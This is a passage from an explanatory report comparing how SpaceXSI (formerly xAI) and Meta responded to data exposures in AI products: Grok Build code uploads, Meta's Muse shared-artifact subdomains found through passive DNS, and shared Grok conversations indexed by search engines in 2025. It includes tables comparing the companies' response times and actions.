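Musk said that keeping some data was useful for debugging and that the company always respected privacy settings. Gergely objected that debugging doesn't require passwords or a project's full history. Musk's claim may be true of the settings that control what the company keeps, but it would still have misled someone who had turned off "Improve the model" and assumed their code was staying on their computer.

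The decision to release the code seems to have been quick. According to Gergely, Musk committed to the release a few hours after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticised the uploads on X. The company published the code a day later, on 15 July. An engineer who tried to run the code's tests got more than 190 errors.

Willison found remnants of the upload system in the released code, including a function that now only returned an error. The release did not include the code's earlier history, so outsiders couldn't use it to find out when or why the company had added the uploads. They could check what the released tool would send, but not what data the company still stored.

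### Whether SpaceXSI deleted the uploaded code

There is no known public confirmation that SpaceXSI finished deleting the uploads. In the statement Willison quotes, SpaceXSI referred to "all retained data deleted" in one sentence but said "we are deleting" it in a later one. On 14 July, cereblab added a note that the deletion had not yet been confirmed complete.

SpaceXSI may well have deleted everything, since Musk had publicly promised it and the company had little reason to keep data that had become embarrassing. But users had only the company's word for it, and Axios asked how customers could verify the deletion independently. An outside auditor could have checked the storage and the deletion records. Even a dated announcement that the deletion was complete would have been better than two conflicting sentences.

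CyberInsider reported that two days after Musk's promise, the company still hadn't published an advisory explaining what it had collected, how many people were affected or how long it had kept the data. It also hadn't said whether it would notify the affected users. Since users had to log in to the tool, SpaceXSI could probably have identified many of the accounts involved.

Users needed that notice because they might not know what their repositories contained. The Hacker News points out that even a password deleted from the current files would have been sent along with the project's history. Once SpaceXSI had deleted its copy, it might not have been able to tell a programmer what it had received. Ideally, it should have warned people first and deleted the data soon afterwards.

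### October 2026: Muse

Claroc found a similar exposure in Muse, an AI agent from Meta, a month before it reported on Grok Build. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, wrote that "we disabled sharing immediately".

Each shared Muse item had its own subdomain, as Grok apps do. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) explains that Meta built the subdomain from the item's title and a random code. Claroc gave the invented example "home-sale-budget-9f21c8a3". Using the title was arguably worse than using four random words, because the title in the DNS records could reveal something private to someone who never opened the page.

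Claroc found more than 6,800 addresses this way. Washenko (2026) writes in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* that the researchers accessed 6,800 conversations, but KIberblick reports that they opened only a few hundred pages. Most of those pages were harmless, but the others included a small business owner's loan application and a company's holiday schedule with employees' names.

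Meta disputed part of Claroc's description. Europa Press' *Meta reactiva la función de compartir contenido de Muse* (2026) reports Meta's position that the problem affected only "artifacts", its term for a type of content made with Muse, and not shared chats. That would make the problem narrower than some headlines suggested, but a loan application is as private in an artifact as in a chat.

Claroc reported the problem on 8 October through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws, and published its findings on 18 October. Two days later, the technology site Ars Technica asked Meta about them, and Meta said it would suspend sharing. In a check that day, none of 40 previously open pages loaded.

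Meta turned sharing off two days after Claroc published and 12 days after the private report, so "immediately" is accurate only if counted from the press enquiry. It isn't publicly known what happened to the private report during those 12 days. Meta had a fix ready about two days after the suspension, which suggests either that the repair was simple or that engineers had already started on it.

Singleton announced on 22 October that sharing was back. Artifacts shared before the fix had new addresses, and anyone who opened an old link would see instructions to ask the sharer for the new one. This protected old pages as well as new ones. Singleton acknowledged that it caused some inconvenience but said protecting users' data had to come first.

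The fix couldn't remove the old titles from passive DNS databases, or the more than 75 saved Muse pages that Claroc had found on urlscan.io, a public service that scans web pages and keeps copies. Visitors to old links would see Meta's note, but neither KIberblick nor Europa Press mentions Meta directly notifying the people who had shared the items.

Claroc gave SpaceXSI only two days' notice in November. The Meta case makes that easier to understand, since Meta had ten days' notice and sharing stayed on throughout. But one slow response from a different company is a weak reason to give SpaceXSI less time.

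Claroc's Muse findings also gave SpaceXSI a warning, because they came out three weeks before Claroc first wrote about the Grok apps and the two products used nearly the same kind of address. A security team that followed news about rival products could have searched passive DNS for grok.me the week the Muse findings were published. It is not known whether anyone at SpaceXSI did.

### August 2025: shared Grok conversations

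An earlier case involved Grok, when the company was still called xAI. Digital Journal's *Exposed* reports that more than 370,000 Grok conversations had become searchable on Google and other search engines. Grok's Share button created a public page for each conversation, with no access control and no "noindex" tag, which sites use to ask search engines to leave a page out of their results.

Users had clicked Share, but many probably meant to show a conversation to one person or save it for themselves. Strangers found the conversations through search engines, so a noindex tag would have helped in 2025. It would not have stopped Claroc's scan, which used passive DNS.

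The company is not known to have responded to the indexing, at the time or since. It may have added noindex tags or asked search engines to remove the pages without announcing it. Digital Journal advised users to find and delete their own exposed conversations, which is a lot of work for someone who may not remember what they shared.

A few weeks earlier, some shared ChatGPT conversations had also turned up in search results after users opted to make them "discoverable". That choice arguably gave them a clearer warning than Grok's users received. According to Digital Journal, OpenAI disabled the feature and coordinated the removal of the pages.

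The 2025 exposure also makes the design of Grok Build harder to excuse. Strangers had already found Grok pages shared by link, on a much larger scale, about a year before the app builder came out. The company could have learned of the risk from that exposure without knowing about passive DNS.

### Figures for other app builders

No study gives a figure for Lovable, Bolt or Replit comparable to Claroc's 94.7%. A photo caption in IBTimes UK says all three had faced similar scrutiny and that researchers had reported more sensitive data on Grok, but it gives no numbers.

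The nearest published figures are from Red Access, whose research covered Lovable and Replit but not Bolt.

| | Public items found | With sensitive material | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Access, four builders | 380,000 | About 5,000, corporate data only | 1.3% |
| Claroc, Grok Build | 35,578 | About 3,560, sensitive or internal | 10% |

The caption is wrong if it means the number of sensitive items, because Red Access found more. It could be right about the share, but the difference may come largely from how the two firms counted. Claroc's category was broader, and the firms may have defined "sensitive" differently. Red Access also counted only public items, so its total can't show what proportion of all published apps were open.

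### Comparing the responses

The table measures each company's first action from the earliest known report, private or public.

| | Grok conversations, August 2025 | Code uploads, July 2026 | Muse, October 2026 | Grok Build apps, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known action | None | Within 3 days | After 12 days | Within 3 days |
| What the company turned off | Nothing known | Repository uploads, apparently for all users | All sharing, for about 2 days | 24 staff-built apps |
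| What it promised | Nothing known | To delete all uploaded data | To review how people could find the links | Nothing known |
| Known notice to those affected | None | Public posts only | Public post and a note on old links | None |
| What is known about the result | No confirmed fix | Uploads stopped, deletion unconfirmed | 40 checked pages closed, sharing returned with new addresses | Staff-built apps closed, according to Claroc |

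SpaceXSI's action in November was faster than Meta's (first row), but it covered only 24 apps, while Meta's covered everything that people had shared through the affected feature. The speed with which SpaceXSI closed its own sales documents did not help a hospital with an open roster on Grok Build.

Stopping the code uploads in July had almost no effect on users, because the tool separately sent the model the files it needed and could keep working. Closing every open Grok app in November would have broken thousands of harmless ones, so the July response isn't a fair standard for the November one. SpaceXSI therefore had a possible reason to move more slowly in November, though it hasn't publicly given this reason.

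Muse is a closer comparison because suspending sharing there also broke harmless pages, which Meta accepted for two days while it fixed the addresses. SpaceXSI could point out that Grok creators could already restrict an app to "Only you" or "Invited users" without waiting for the company, while Muse, according to Claroc, offered only link sharing. But those settings helped only creators who knew their app was open. A short suspension would have protected the others while SpaceXSI looked for apps with private data.

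Emailing the apps' creators would not have broken any apps, so the risk of breakage doesn't explain why SpaceXSI isn't known to have warned them.
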